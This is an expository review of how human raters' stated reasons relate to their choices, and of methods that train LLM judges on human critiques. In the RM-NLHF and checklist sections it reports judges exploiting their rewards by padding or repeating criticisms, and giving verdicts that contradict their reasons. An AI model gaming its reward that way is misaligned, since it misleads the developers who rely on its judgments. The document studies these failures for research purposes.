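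Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish such non-attitudes from constructed preferences, the kind Wu suspected, which people build from whatever considerations come to mind. A constructed preference carries some information, but it can change with the wording of the question or the order of the options. Raters with stable preferences can also interpret the question differently from one another. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another emotionally supportive.

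Ghafouri and colleagues draw their evidence from PRISM and from PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Removing any group of raters would flip some verdicts, because close votes tip easily and a smaller panel is less stable. But they also report that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so a developer can't count on it to average out.

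Researchers need many judgments from each person to tell an inconsistent rater from one they have measured badly. In the PRISM analysis, weights estimated from half of a person's conversations had almost no correlation with those from the other half (0.02 on average). But when the researchers simulated raters with stable differences in taste of the size they had estimated, the correlations were just as close to zero, so six conversations were too few to show whether a person was consistent.

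Agreement between raters does not establish that their judgments are reliable either. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement in HelpSteer3, but they calculated it after keeping the three most similar judgments of each pair and discarding pairs on which even those three differed widely. This is a sensible way to clean the labels, but it does not show whether the same person would give the same answer a week later.

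Each of these categories implies a different kind of error in the stated reasons. A rater with no preference who picks the response on the left and writes "clearer" has given a reason that had nothing to do with the choice. A rater who constructs a preference may correctly report that it was based on clarity, but that reason is a poor guide to what they will choose tomorrow. A rater with a consistent preference can still be wrong about its cause. If someone always picks the longer response and always writes "more accurate", no test of consistency would detect the error.

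### What raters look at before choosing

Records of how people read are evidence that does not depend on what they say. De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of responses from the Anthropic dataset. Their 300 raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them, which recorded what each rater read, in what order and for how long. Earlier research found that such records resemble eye-tracking data. Three raters judged each pair, then picked a reason from a list: more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful or other.

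In 54% of trials, raters went back to a section they had already left. In 38.4% of trials they reread the response they went on to choose, and in 25.4% they reread the one they rejected. When they reread anything, they finished by reading the response they chose 74% of the time. De Langis and colleagues suggest this was a final check before submitting.

If so, many raters had a favourite before they finished reading, and part of their reading may have served to confirm it. They could have collected reasons for the favourite before anyone asked for one. But the order of reading does not show when they decided, and the record is equally compatible with raters who were undecided until the second reading and chose the response because of what they found there.

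The traces are more useful for ruling out reasons. Raters often skipped the later parts of responses. If a rater never uncovered an error in the last paragraph, that error cannot be why they rejected the response, even if they cite it afterwards. Likewise, "more accurate" is at best a judgment about the part they read. Comparing each stated reason with the words the rater uncovered could expose some false reasons without tricking raters or planting an influence.

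Length is an exception, because a rater can see how long a blurred response is without uncovering any of its words. The list of reasons included "more concise" but not "longer" or "more detailed", so a rater drawn to the longer response would have had to choose "more helpful", "more accurate" or "other".

Raters who reread responses tended to agree more with other raters, while long reading times and frequent switches between sections were associated with less agreement. Difficult pairs could cause both the slow reading and the disagreement, so telling raters to read faster would not necessarily make them agree more. But slow reading with many switches may help a developer identify close comparisons, where a confident written reason deserves less trust.

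## How being asked for reasons changes the judgment

Comparing a rater's stated reasons with the rater's choices assumes that the choices would have been the same if nobody had asked for reasons. Psychologists have tested this assumption by asking only some people to explain their preferences, then comparing what the two groups prefer. In some of these experiments, giving reasons seems to have made people's choices worse.

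### Jams, courses and posters

In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half explained how they had chosen their university major. Everyone then rated the jams. The rankings of the students who wrote about their major had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts', compared with 0.11 for the students who gave reasons about the jams. Newell and Shanks describe the study in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book *Open Minded* published on The MIT Press Reader.

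In a second study, 243 students chose courses for the following semester. Before choosing, some analysed why they felt as they did about the courses, and others rated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices matched expert opinion less well than those of students who did neither. Wilson and Schooler argue that giving reasons can draw attention to the wrong criteria, while rating many attributes can make all the options look more alike.

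Someone who likes a jam that experts dislike hasn't made a mistake, so the next study measured whether people stayed happy with their choice. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters. Two showed paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as one of a cat on a rope captioned "Gimme a Break". Some of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others answered questions about their studies. All of them rated the posters and then chose one to take home.

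In the control group, 20 of 21 women (95%) took a poster of a painting, compared with 14 of the 22 (64%) who had given reasons. About 25 days later, an experimenter phoned the women to ask, among other things, whether they had hung the poster up and how much they would sell it for. Across five such measures, the women who had given reasons were on average about half a standard deviation less satisfied.

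### Reasons that are easy to put into words

As in Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people name reasons that sound plausible, and Wilson and colleagues add that these also tend to be the easiest to put into words. Someone who likes a Monet may find it easiest to say that some of the colours aren't pleasing and that a haystack is a boring subject. If those reasons imply a different opinion, the person may adopt it for a while. The first reaction returns once the person forgets the reasons.

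The women's reasons fit this account. They gave about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, although almost nobody in the control group wanted one. The opinion implied by a woman's reasons also correlated with her later ratings, at 0.93 on average.

These reasons probably misdescribe the women's first reactions, but they seem to have helped cause the choices that followed. So asking people for reasons before they choose can make the stated reasons more faithful but the choice worse.

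The later dissatisfaction is harder to explain. It developed after the choice, since the women who had given reasons initially rated their chosen posters slightly higher than the control group did. As the theory predicts, the least satisfied were those who had given reasons and taken a humorous poster, but the experimenter reached only six of them. Women who gave reasons and still took a painting were also less satisfied than control women who took one. The theory doesn't predict that, since giving reasons apparently hadn't changed their choice. The groups were so small that this difference could be due to chance.

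### Limits and opposite results

Newell and Shanks suggest that students in the jam study may have matched their ratings to their reasons because they expected someone to check for consistency. That is less likely in the poster study. The women knew they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, the experimenter threw the sheet away, and each woman chose her poster alone.

Newell and Shanks also point out that most of the jam tasters explained their opinions only after trying all five jams, when they may have been confusing the flavours. Five students who gave reasons after each jam agreed more closely with the experts, but five people are too few to be conclusive. Memory is a less likely explanation for the poster result, because the women wrote their reasons while sitting about three metres from the posters.

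People often cite the jam study as a reason to trust the unconscious mind. A related theory held that people make better complex decisions when a distraction lets them think unconsciously, but a Dutch experiment with almost 400 people found no advantage. That result doesn't count against the jam study, which tested the effect of giving reasons, not distraction.

By Wilson and colleagues' account, giving reasons should do little harm when the obvious reasons are the real ones, as they probably are for liking a can opener, or when a wrong reason supports the first reaction. Someone who likes a painting and wrongly credits its colours will still like it. Knowledge may also help. Giving reasons had less effect on the ratings of women who had taken more art courses, but the difference between the groups was not statistically reliable.

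Listing reasons can also improve judgment. In an older experiment with two-option quiz questions, people who listed reasons for and against each option before answering were much better at judging how likely they were to be right. In a follow-up, the benefit came from listing reasons against the chosen answer.

### Making crowd workers support their labels

Researchers who pay people to label data have also found benefits from asking for reasons. McDonnell, Lease and colleagues (2016), in *Why Is That Relevant?*, asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for short paid tasks, whether web pages were relevant to a search. In one version, workers gave only a label, while in another they also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020), in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing*, analysed the experiment more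 fully. Each version covered 700 pages, with five workers per page.

| | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between workers (0 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| One worker's label matches the expert label | 65% | 80% |
| Majority label of five workers matches the expert label | 84% | 92% |
| Average time per page, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The researchers calculated these accuracy figures without using the excerpts, so the improvement came from requiring workers to provide them. In an earlier study by other researchers, marking the supporting phrases doubled the time each label took. Kutlu and colleagues' workers were also slower at first, but those who completed at least 20 tasks became almost as fast as workers who gave only labels.

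Kutlu and colleagues suggest that having to find support makes people read more carefully, and that workers are less tempted to cheat when someone can easily check their excerpt. The second explanation is about accountability, the expectation of having to answer for one's judgments. The experiment can't separate the two explanations. To do that, researchers would have to require excerpts from all workers but tell only some of them that someone would read the excerpts.

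Differences between the workers may also explain part of the gain. Both versions paid five cents, and Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some people may have avoided or abandoned the version that looked like more work. If those people were the careless ones, accuracy would rise even if giving excerpts improved nobody's judgment. Differences in experience don't explain the gain, because experienced and inexperienced workers did similar shares of both versions and both groups were more accurate when they had to give excerpts.

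Kutlu and colleagues also review studies with less encouraging results. In one, asking workers to justify image labels in their own words did not improve accuracy by itself. In another, workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them after reading an argument for the opposite answer. Accuracy generally rose, but spending the same money on more labels raised it further.

Asking for reasons seems to improve judgments of web pages and worsen judgments of jams, even though experts set the standard for both. One likely explanation is that the evidence for a page's relevance is already in words, while much of what makes a jam good is hard to describe. The workers may also have had more room to improve, since someone earning five cents a page has little reason to read closely. No one has directly tested either explanation.

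The excerpts also don't show what caused a label. Kutlu and colleagues expected workers to save time by choosing suitable sentences near the top of the page, even if something else had convinced them. A reviewer can still use an excerpt to check whether the label is right. In a third version of the task, other workers saw the first worker's label and excerpt and could change the label. They corrected 82% of the errors without introducing new ones.

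### When and how a form asks

A reason written after a label can't change that label, though it may affect later choices, as it did in the swap experiments. But raters who expect a comment box may start collecting reasons while they read, so moving the box below the label doesn't remove its influence.

What raters write may also depend on whether they see one response or two. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) had people score individual responses from 1 to 7, and separately had people choose between pairs. They converted the scores into preferences and found that the two formats disagreed on 59% of 500 pairs.

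Most of those disagreements were between a tie in one format and a preference in the other. The two formats produced opposite preferences in only 14% of pairs. If a tie against a preference counts as half an agreement, the formats agreed 63% of the time. By the same scoring, Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between one person's rankings and the majority view of three others. Much of the apparent effect of format may therefore be ordinary disagreement between raters.

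The written explanations, which came from different people for each format, do suggest a difference. In one example, both responses failed to follow detailed instructions for writing a fill-in-the-blank question. People comparing them mostly preferred the second, and one called the first "kind of boring in comparison". People scoring each response alone gave the first 4 out of 7 and the second only 2, listing the rules the second had broken. When a question had a simple factual answer, such as who had scored the most goals for Manchester United, people in both formats just said which response was correct.

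These examples come from only 50 prompts and don't support a general rule about what each format rewards, although it makes sense that a comparison draws attention to differences and a single response draws attention to the instructions. The paper's abstract describes a case in which raters scored a denser response higher but preferred accuracy in comparisons. In the fill-in-the-blank example, Bansal and colleagues report the reverse, with density helping in the comparison and hurting the score.

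### Explain first or answer first

*A Closer Look into Automatic Evaluation Using Large Language Models* (2023) recommended always asking ChatGPT to explain its ratings, and found no significant difference between explaining before the rating and explaining after it. An explanation written after the rating can't affect it, so any benefit in that case must come from the instruction to explain.

A later paper, *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), compared LLM judges that gave an explanation before their verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. Without the explanation, most judges became less consistent, though not necessarily less accurate, on both easy and hard pairs. On the hard pairs, consistency fell most for weaker models such as Qwen3-30B, while top models such as DeepSeek-V3 stayed about as consistent or became more so.

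The kind of explanation seems to matter too. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tried six prompts for deciding whether patients qualify for clinical trials. The prompt that made the model assess each criterion separately before giving a verdict beat the others, including one for free step-by-step reasoning and one for a bare verdict. Its lead may be partly luck, because the researchers picked it by its score on the same development cases. But an assessment of each criterion is easy to check, as the workers' excerpts were, because a reader can compare it with the patient's record.

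Comparing judges with and without explanations is becoming harder because some models reason even when not asked to. *SLMJury* (2026) limited judges to ten tokens for a one-word verdict and allowed 8,192 for a reasoned one. Models that always reason before answering used up the ten tokens before reaching a verdict.

Putting the explanation before the verdict also moves the decision into the explanation. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tried to measure whether judges had seriously considered saying that the evidence conflicted, using the probabilities of the possible verdicts at the point where the judge wrote one down. This didn't work, because the judge had already committed to a verdict in its reasoning and was only copying it. Similarly, if a judge opens with "Response A is clearly stronger", the rest of its analysis may explain a decision it has already made, even though the analysis comes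 before the official verdict.

Even when an explanation determines the verdict, it can omit what shaped it, as Zaman and Srivastava found with hints. For example, a judge might praise a response as thorough because it is long, then base the verdict on that praise without mentioning length.

### Designing a rating form

Whether a form asks for reasons should depend on the purpose of the comparison. If raters are looking for factual errors, the search experiment supports requiring an excerpt, which can show that a response contains an error but not that it contains none. Kutlu and colleagues had the same problem with irrelevant pages, since an irrelevant passage doesn't prove that the rest of the page is irrelevant.

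For tone, style or humour, the poster study suggests collecting each rater's choice before mentioning reasons, or getting the reasons from different people. Developers should also be careful about having raters score a list of qualities first, as HelpSteer3's raters did. That resembles the exercise that made students' course choices worse, and it could make two responses seem more alike than they would at first sight. Developers who ask for a reason could also ask what counts against the chosen response. That might make raters less overconfident, but the evidence for this comes from quiz questions.

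None of these studies randomly assigned raters of AI responses to give no reason, a reason before choosing, or a reason after choosing. A developer could do this by giving all three groups the same pairs of responses, some with planted errors and some with padding. The results would show whether giving reasons helps raters find errors, how much it changes the weight they give to length, and whether they make the same choices a few weeks later. A fourth group could write reasons that nobody would read, to help measure the effect of accountability. Testing model judges under the first three conditions would show whether explaining first makes them less likely to prefer padding or only gives them better arguments for preferring it.

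## Training on human rationales and critiques

Asking for reasons can change a judgment, but many developers ask anyway because a label alone carries little information. A choice between two responses carries at most one bit, and less when the choice is predictable. If a reward model already gives one response a 90% chance of winning, the label adds only about half a bit on average. The two responses may differ in accuracy, length, tone, layout and a dozen other ways. Even if just one of these 16 differences decided the choice, identifying it would take four bits, and so at least four well-chosen comparisons.

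A rater who writes "the second paragraph gets the date wrong" may have given the developer the answer, depending on whether the sentence describes the response or the rater's choice.

### Using reasons to fill in missing comparisons

Early methods such as ILF, which Li and colleagues cite, trained models on revisions based on written feedback. In Self-Refine, the model writes the feedback itself. Neither depends on why anyone preferred a response, because good advice can improve an answer regardless of why someone gave the advice.

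Other researchers used reasons to work out what a person wants. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) consider a person choosing between two mushrooms. The choice shows which mushroom the person prefers, but not why, for example that green ones are zestier. They therefore ask which features mattered, and assume that any feature the person leaves out was irrelevant to that choice.

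Suppose two numbers describe each mushroom, and someone prefers (0, 1) to (10, 2) because of the first number. The method swaps the second numbers and adds an invented comparison in which (0, 2) beats (10, 1). A choice with k unmentioned features allows 2^k − 1 such swaps, so eight unmentioned features yield 255 extra training examples. In tests on mushroom picking and flight booking, reward models trained this way learned accurate preferences from fewer comparisons, and people did not find the extra questions significantly more work.

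The method needs the stated reason to be complete. If a rater picks a four-paragraph answer for its length but writes "more accurate", the method can generate a comparison in which a short, accurate answer is labeled better than a long, inaccurate one. The new label may well be wrong about which answer this rater would choose, but it probably matches the rater's view of which ought to win.

### Rewarding critiques that match the rater's

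Newer methods use raters' reasons to train generative reward models, which write a critique before choosing a response. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had such models judge pairs of responses from HelpSteer3, the Nvidia dataset whose raters justified each ranking, and compared the models' critiques with the raters'. They counted the critique as flawed in 26.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts, 33.6% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44.2% of those from a small model trained specifically as a judge. On mathematics problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning.

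Their method, RM-NLHF, pays the judge extra for a critique that resembles the rater's. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, picks out the core arguments in both texts, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice alone. Two arguments match if they make the same point about the same response. Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that match one of the rater's, recall is the share of the rater's arguments that the judge found, and F1 combines them:

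F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If the rater gives two core arguments and the judge gives three, of which two match, precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. If only one matches, F1 is 0.4. The judge's reward is then:

- R = −1 if the output has the wrong format
- R = 0 if the verdict is wrong
- R = 1 + λ × R_process if the verdict is right

R_process is 1 if F1 is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the bonus. During training, the judge writes eight critiques of each pair, and the algorithm makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If all eight reach the right verdict, they get the same reward under verdict-only training, so the judge learns nothing from them. The bonus gives a higher reward to the critiques that resemble the rater's.

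The choice of F1 matters because judges learn to exploit the scoring. When Wang and colleagues rewarded recall alone, the judge listed more and more criticisms, which made it more likely to cover the rater's. Even with F1, the judge began repeating the same criticism later in training, so they told the scoring model to give repetitive critiques zero.

Most preference datasets have no human critiques to compare the judge's critiques with, so RM-NLHF trains a second model, the MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the two responses and the judge's critique. The MetaRM learns from pairs that have human critiques and then scores the judge's critiques of pairs that don't. RM-NLHF updates it throughout training, because the judge's critiques keep changing and a fixed MetaRM becomes less accurate. Without the MetaRM, giving the bonus on only some pairs worked worse than ignoring the human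 critiques entirely.

The main training set had 164,062 pairs, including 36,255 with human critiques. A 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 63.4% across seven benchmarks, compared with 61.6% for the same model trained without the bonus. (The paper reports the first average as 64.8%, but its seven listed scores average 63.4%.) The benefit looked larger when each judge served as the reward model for training another language model. On average, four model judges preferred the results of the model trained with RM-NLHF in 52.3% of cases and those of the other model in 39.4%.

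### Checklists of reasons

A second group at Alibaba, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), made the match stricter in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They used GPT-5 to split each rater's justification into separate points, and had the judge list its own reasons in order of importance. A language model then paired the two lists, using each reason at most once so that one vague statement couldn't match several points.

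The judge gets no reward for a wrong verdict. For a right one, its reward is higher when the reasons that match the rater's come first. If the rater made four points, and the judge's first and third reasons match, the reward is (1/1 + 2/3)/4, or about 0.42. A correct verdict with no matching reasons gets 0, whereas RM-NLHF would still give it 1.

With this reward, a 14-billion-parameter judge averaged 82.9% on two benchmarks, compared with 76.8% after verdict-only training. Before training, the judge's critiques included 25% of the raters' points. Verdict-only training lowered this to 21%, and the combined reward raised it to 37%.

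Verdict-only training also raised the share of the judge's reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other, from 18% to 62%. The researchers suggest that the judge was often picking a winner first and then praising it. Such reasons almost disappeared with the combined reward.

EnGRICH, which appeared in October 2026, keeps the idea of a checklist but has a model write it. Li and colleagues first used a language model to turn human critiques into short lists of checkable points. They then trained one model to write such a list from the prompt and responses alone, and another to mark whether the judge's critique covers each point correctly, omits it or gets it wrong. If m points match, u are missing and e are incorrect, the critique scores:

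Keypoint-F1 = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers two points, omits one and misstates one scores 4/7, or about 0.57. If it omitted the misstated point instead, it would score 0.67, so misstating a point lowers the score more than omitting it. A correct verdict earns 1 plus half of this score.

The checklist also helps with pairs that the judge keeps getting wrong. If all eight attempts pick the wrong response, they all score 0 and training has nothing to reinforce. EnGRICH then shows the judge which points one of its critiques missed or misstated, without revealing the right verdict, and lets it try again. If the new verdict is right, the revised attempt replaces the old one.

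Li and colleagues compared several ways of training two judges. The figures are average scores on seven benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 62.9 | 63.1 |
| Imitating human critiques and verdicts | 61.4 | 65.2 |
| Verdicts only | 65.9 | 67.4 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3 | 67.2 |
| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |
| EnGRICH, with the checklist writer frozen | 66.2 | 66.7 |

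In Li and colleagues' experiments, RM-NLHF did about as well as verdict-only training. They used different starting models and less data than its developers did, so their result doesn't refute the earlier gain, but that gain may depend on such details. Training to copy the human critiques did worse than verdict-only training for both models, perhaps partly because only a fifth of the 60,000 pairs had critiques.

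In the last row, the checklist writer learns from the human critiques and then stops learning. Almost all of the advantage over verdict-only training disappears for one model, and all of it for the other. In the full method, the checklist writer keeps learning while the judge trains. On the four-fifths of pairs without human critiques, it gets a higher reward when its checklist scores critiques with right verdicts above those with wrong ones. Much of EnGRICH's gain therefore seems to come from fitting the checklists to the labels. The human critiques also contributed, since results improved as Li and colleagues increased the number of critiques from none to 12,000.

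### What counts as a flawed critique

All these methods treat the rater's reasons as the right ones, so "flawed" largely means "unlike what the rater wrote". Suppose a rater names one fatal error, and the judge names that error and two others that are just as serious. The judge's critique has a recall of 1 and a precision of 1/3, so its F1 is exactly 0.5. RM-NLHF gives a bonus only when F1 is above 0.5, so the more thorough critique counts as flawed.

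Wang and colleagues checked their measure by labelling 49 model critiques as correct or incorrect. GPT-5-mini's similarity scores agreed with their labels on 42 of them. When they asked GPT-5-mini directly whether each critique was correct, without showing it the rater's text, it agreed with their labels on only 24. The rater's text clearly helped, but with so few cases, the scores' true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

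The share of flawed critiques also depends on how it is measured. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on HelpSteer3, and found unsound reasons behind 12.4% of its correct verdicts, compared with 26.1% in the other study. They used a different reference text and matching rule.

R-Align also comes close to testing whether the reasons have to come from the rater. Many of its training pairs had labels but no critiques, so Gemini 3 Pro was given the winning response and wrote the reference reasons. It couldn't report what had moved the rater, because it was given only the result. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merged several raters' comments into one text. During training, the judge received a reward only if its verdict was right and its critique captured the main reasons in the reference.

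Training on these reasons still helped, even though an outsider wrote many of them afterwards. On HelpSteer3, 46.9% of a 14-billion-parameter judge's correct verdicts had mismatched reasons after verdict-only training, compared with 29.2% after R-Align. Language models trained with the R-Align judges also improved more in science, coding, instruction following and general tasks than those trained with verdict-only judges.

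R-Align improved the judge's verdicts on one benchmark but not on another. On RewardBench 2, which includes many questions of fact, mathematics and instruction following, accuracy was 92.0% with R-Align and 88.1% without it. On PPE-Preference, a set of human preferences, it was 65.7% either way. One would expect this if training on the reasons helped the judge find errors but not predict people's tastes. But the smaller, 8-billion-parameter judge barely improved on either benchmark, so the pattern is only suggestive.

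For more than a third of the PPE-Preference pairs, Gemini 3 Pro wrote reference reasons defending a response it did not itself prefer. When it judged those pairs without seeing the labels, it agreed with the human choice only 62.7% of the time. This is much like explaining a swapped photograph, except that nobody told the model the choice was its own. Gemini 3 Pro also did the scoring, so the rate of mismatched reasons in its own critiques, by far the lowest at 1.6%, mostly reflects its agreement with itself.

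### Three uses of a critique

A rater can use a critique to describe the responses, state what caused their preference, or justify that preference, and each kind of critique has a different use. In an example from *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, a user asks for "powerful ads for Tips", mentions playing a game in advance to relieve stress, and sets a "count limit" of 100. Response A offers four ads with hashtags, and Response B offers three ads under bold headings. The rater prefers B, writing that A never names the product, exceeds 100 characters, and uses hashtags, which are inappropriate in ads. The rater adds that B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

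A developer can treat the critique as a set of claims about the responses, most of which anyone can check. Response A never mentions "Tips", and Response B never mentions playing in advance. The point about length is only partly right, because three of A's four ads exceed 100 characters only when hashtags are counted, and the fourth never does. Whether hashtags suit an ad is a matter of opinion.

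A developer can also treat the critique as a report of why the rater chose B. Counting characters can't verify that report, because the rater might have chosen B for its tidy layout and found the other faults while filling in the form. To find out, the developer would have to show the same rater, or many similar ones, a version of A that names the product and drops the hashtags, and a version of B without headings, and see which changes affect the choice.

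Two OpenAI models' scores on this example show how much the two uses can differ. Both models chose B. The stronger one, o3, identified three of the rater's four points. The weaker one, o3-mini, praised B's emoji, its clear labels and a heading that described the ads as "Under 100 Characters", and scored zero. These are poor grounds for preferring an ad, since the heading could be wrong about the length. But if layout did decide the rater's choice, o3-mini described the cause better than the rater did.

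Finally, the developer can treat the critique as a standard that the rater endorses, for example, that an ad should name the product and respect the length limit. The rater can sincerely hold this standard even if it played no part in the choice, but the developer needs to know whether the rater would stand by it in other cases. The developer could ask whether an ad without the product's name should lose to a duller one that includes it, or whether hashtags are acceptable on social media. Many raters might insist on the product's name but allow hashtags on social media.

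Peng and colleagues' invented comparisons depend on a critique accurately reporting the rater's reasons, at least if the comparisons are meant to predict choices. A judge that has to find errors needs critiques that make accurate claims about the response. A developer deciding what a judge should reward needs critiques that express standards, and may want them from several raters, since one person's dislike of hashtags is a weak basis for a general rule.

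### What a judge learns from reasons given afterwards

All the methods that reward critiques first require the judge's verdict to match the rater's label. If raters often choose a response because it is longer but write that it is "more accurate", the judge gets the most reward by picking the longer response and calling it more accurate. If it picked the same response but cited length, it would lose the critique bonus, because no rater gave that reason. Training on confabulated reasons could therefore teach a judge to leave out the same influences that raters leave out.

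Training on human critiques could also make the judge better than its raters. Having to name errors may lead the judge to check for them, and any it finds may change its verdict. RM-NLHF's critiques give some evidence of this. They used words such as "incorrect" and "unrelated" more often than the critiques of a verdict-only judge, which more often used "comprehensive", "clear" and "detailed". They also contained 4,436 different adjectives and verbs, compared with 1,633 for the verdict-only judge. The language model trained with the RM-NLHF judge wrote shorter responses than the one trained with the verdict-only judge, which suggests that the RM-NLHF judge rewarded length less.

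If so, the judge learned the standard in the raters' critiques and relied less on a habit in their choices. But the judge's vocabulary could change without changing its verdicts, and shorter responses are indirect evidence.

A judge can also write a good critique without basing its verdict on it. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that when only the reasons were rewarded, the judge began giving verdicts that contradicted them. Rewarding both the reasons and the verdict removes the incentive for an open contradiction, but the two might still come from separate shortcuts. Measuring how closely the critique matches a rater's text can't reveal this. Researchers could instead replace a true criticism in the judge's critique with a false one, let the judge continue from there, and see whether the verdict changes.

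The quality of a judge's critiques seems to be related to how well a model trained with that judge performs. Lai and colleagues compared two judges with nearly the same accuracy on HelpSteer3, 74.7% and 74.1%, but different rates of mismatched reasons, 59.0% and 40.0%. They used each judge to train a copy of the same language model. Rewards rose steadily in both cases, but the model trained with the judge that gave more mismatched reasons got much worse on outside tests, while the other improved. The comparison included only two judges, which also differed in size and training, so other explanations are possible.

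### Judging a critique by the revision it leads to

A developer who only wants useful criticism doesn't need the rater's reasons. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) rewards a critique when it leads to a better answer. A model writes an answer, a critic comments on it, and the first model produces five revisions. A judge then compares each revision with the original, giving 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it is worse. The critique's reward is the average of these scores, so a critique that leads to three better revisions, one tie and one worse revision gets 0.7.

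They tested this on conversation, summaries, questions, mathematics and code. With an untrained LLaMA-2-7B as critic, revisions scored 70.8 out of 100 on this measure. Training the critic on the results of revisions raised the score to 81.1, while training it on a judge's direct preferences between critiques raised it only to 72.3. So critiques that look better to a judge may not be much more useful, much as plausible explanations may not be faithful.

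The score is a limited test of whether a critique is true. Models that revised their answers without an outside critic still scored 72.6, so some of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. A mistaken criticism could also prompt a useful rewrite, and a judge biased toward long answers will reward critiques that lead to more detail. Tests with checkable answers help reduce these problems. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro edit answers and told it to change only what the critique called for. The edited code passed all its tests 87.2% of the time with RM-NLHF's critiques and 82.3% with the verdict-only judge's. The difference was smaller in mathematics, at 68.4% against 67.0%.

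### How accurate are human critiques?

Studies that use human critiques as the standard seldom measure how often those critiques are true, but their filtering gives some indirect evidence. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* describes a test on creative writing for which three people annotated each of 350 cases. The test kept only the 207 cases on which all three agreed. This suggests that a single rater's critique is a shaky standard for this kind of text, even though people can disagree about a story without any of them being wrong.

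For HelpSteer3, the same researchers kept only justifications that produced three to seven separate points, because they found that shorter and longer lists often came from poor feedback. They also told GPT-5 to drop generic, subjective statements and keep concrete ones. This makes the lists more useful as claims about the responses, but it may remove the most candid reports of what influenced a rater, such as "I just liked this one more". The researchers read 93 of the lists and found that these reflected the raters' original text, which supports the accuracy of GPT-5's summaries but doesn't show that the raters were correct.

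Even a factual claim can be hard to score as right or wrong. In an example from RM-NLHF, a human critique says that blaming the French Revolution mainly on Louis XVI's weak leadership is historically inaccurate. Many historians would call this explanation an oversimplification. An audit would need experts to check each claim separately and mark some as disputable.

Code is easier to check, and a model can help people critique it better. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers trained a model called CriticGPT to find errors in code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred its critiques to those of paid human reviewers in 63% of cases, but it also reported errors that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many real errors as the model did alone, and reported fewer false ones.

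This doesn't show that a model would help as much with tone or humour, where there is no test to run. Also, if a rater chooses a response and then copies the true errors from a model's list into the comment box, the critique will be more accurate but contain less information about why the rater made that choice.

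## Testing and training self-explanations by prediction

A critique can help a developer even if it doesn't describe why its writer preferred a response, but a self-explanation is meant only to describe what produced the model's output. Tests with planted cues check whether the explanation mentions one influence. A broader test is to use the explanation to predict how the model will respond to other inputs. If a model rejects a loan application and gives the applicant's debts as the reason, it should be more likely to approve a similar applicant who owes less.

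Simulatability is how much an explanation helps a person or another language model predict what the explainer will do on other inputs.

### Measuring the gain

To test a model's self-explanation, researchers ask the model a question and have it explain its answer. They then choose a related question, which they call a counterfactual. A predictor sees the original question, the model's answer and the counterfactual, and guesses how the model will answer the counterfactual. It guesses again after seeing the explanation. Finally, the model answers the counterfactual, and the researchers count the correct guesses made with and without the explanation.

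raw gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

normalised gain = raw gain / (1 − accuracy without explanation)

Suppose a predictor is right on 700 of 1,000 related questions without the explanations and on 790 with them. The raw gain is 9 percentage points and the normalised gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, meaning the explanations removed 30% of the predictor's errors. If the predictor had improved from 900 to 930, the raw gain would be 3 points but the normalised gain still 30%.

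Both gains are net figures. Ninety fewer errors could mean that the explanations corrected 90 wrong guesses and made no right guesses wrong, or that they corrected 150 and made 60 right guesses wrong. Both gains are negative if the explanations make more guesses wrong than they correct.

### How much models' explanations help

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) proposed the normalised gain and measured it for 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. Most of the questions came from public records. A model might use a short description to decide whether a patient had heart disease or whether an employee would soon leave. The related question described another real patient or employee who differed in at most two features, such as age. Five language models made the predictions for 7,000 pairs of questions.

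Every model's explanations improved predictions on average. The raw gains ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 points and the normalised gains from 11.0 to 36.5%, so nearly two-thirds of the errors remained even for the model with the largest normalised gain. The average normalised gain varied by task, from 42.8% for diabetes to 6.0% for dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For some combinations of model and task, the explanations made no detectable difference or made predictions worse.

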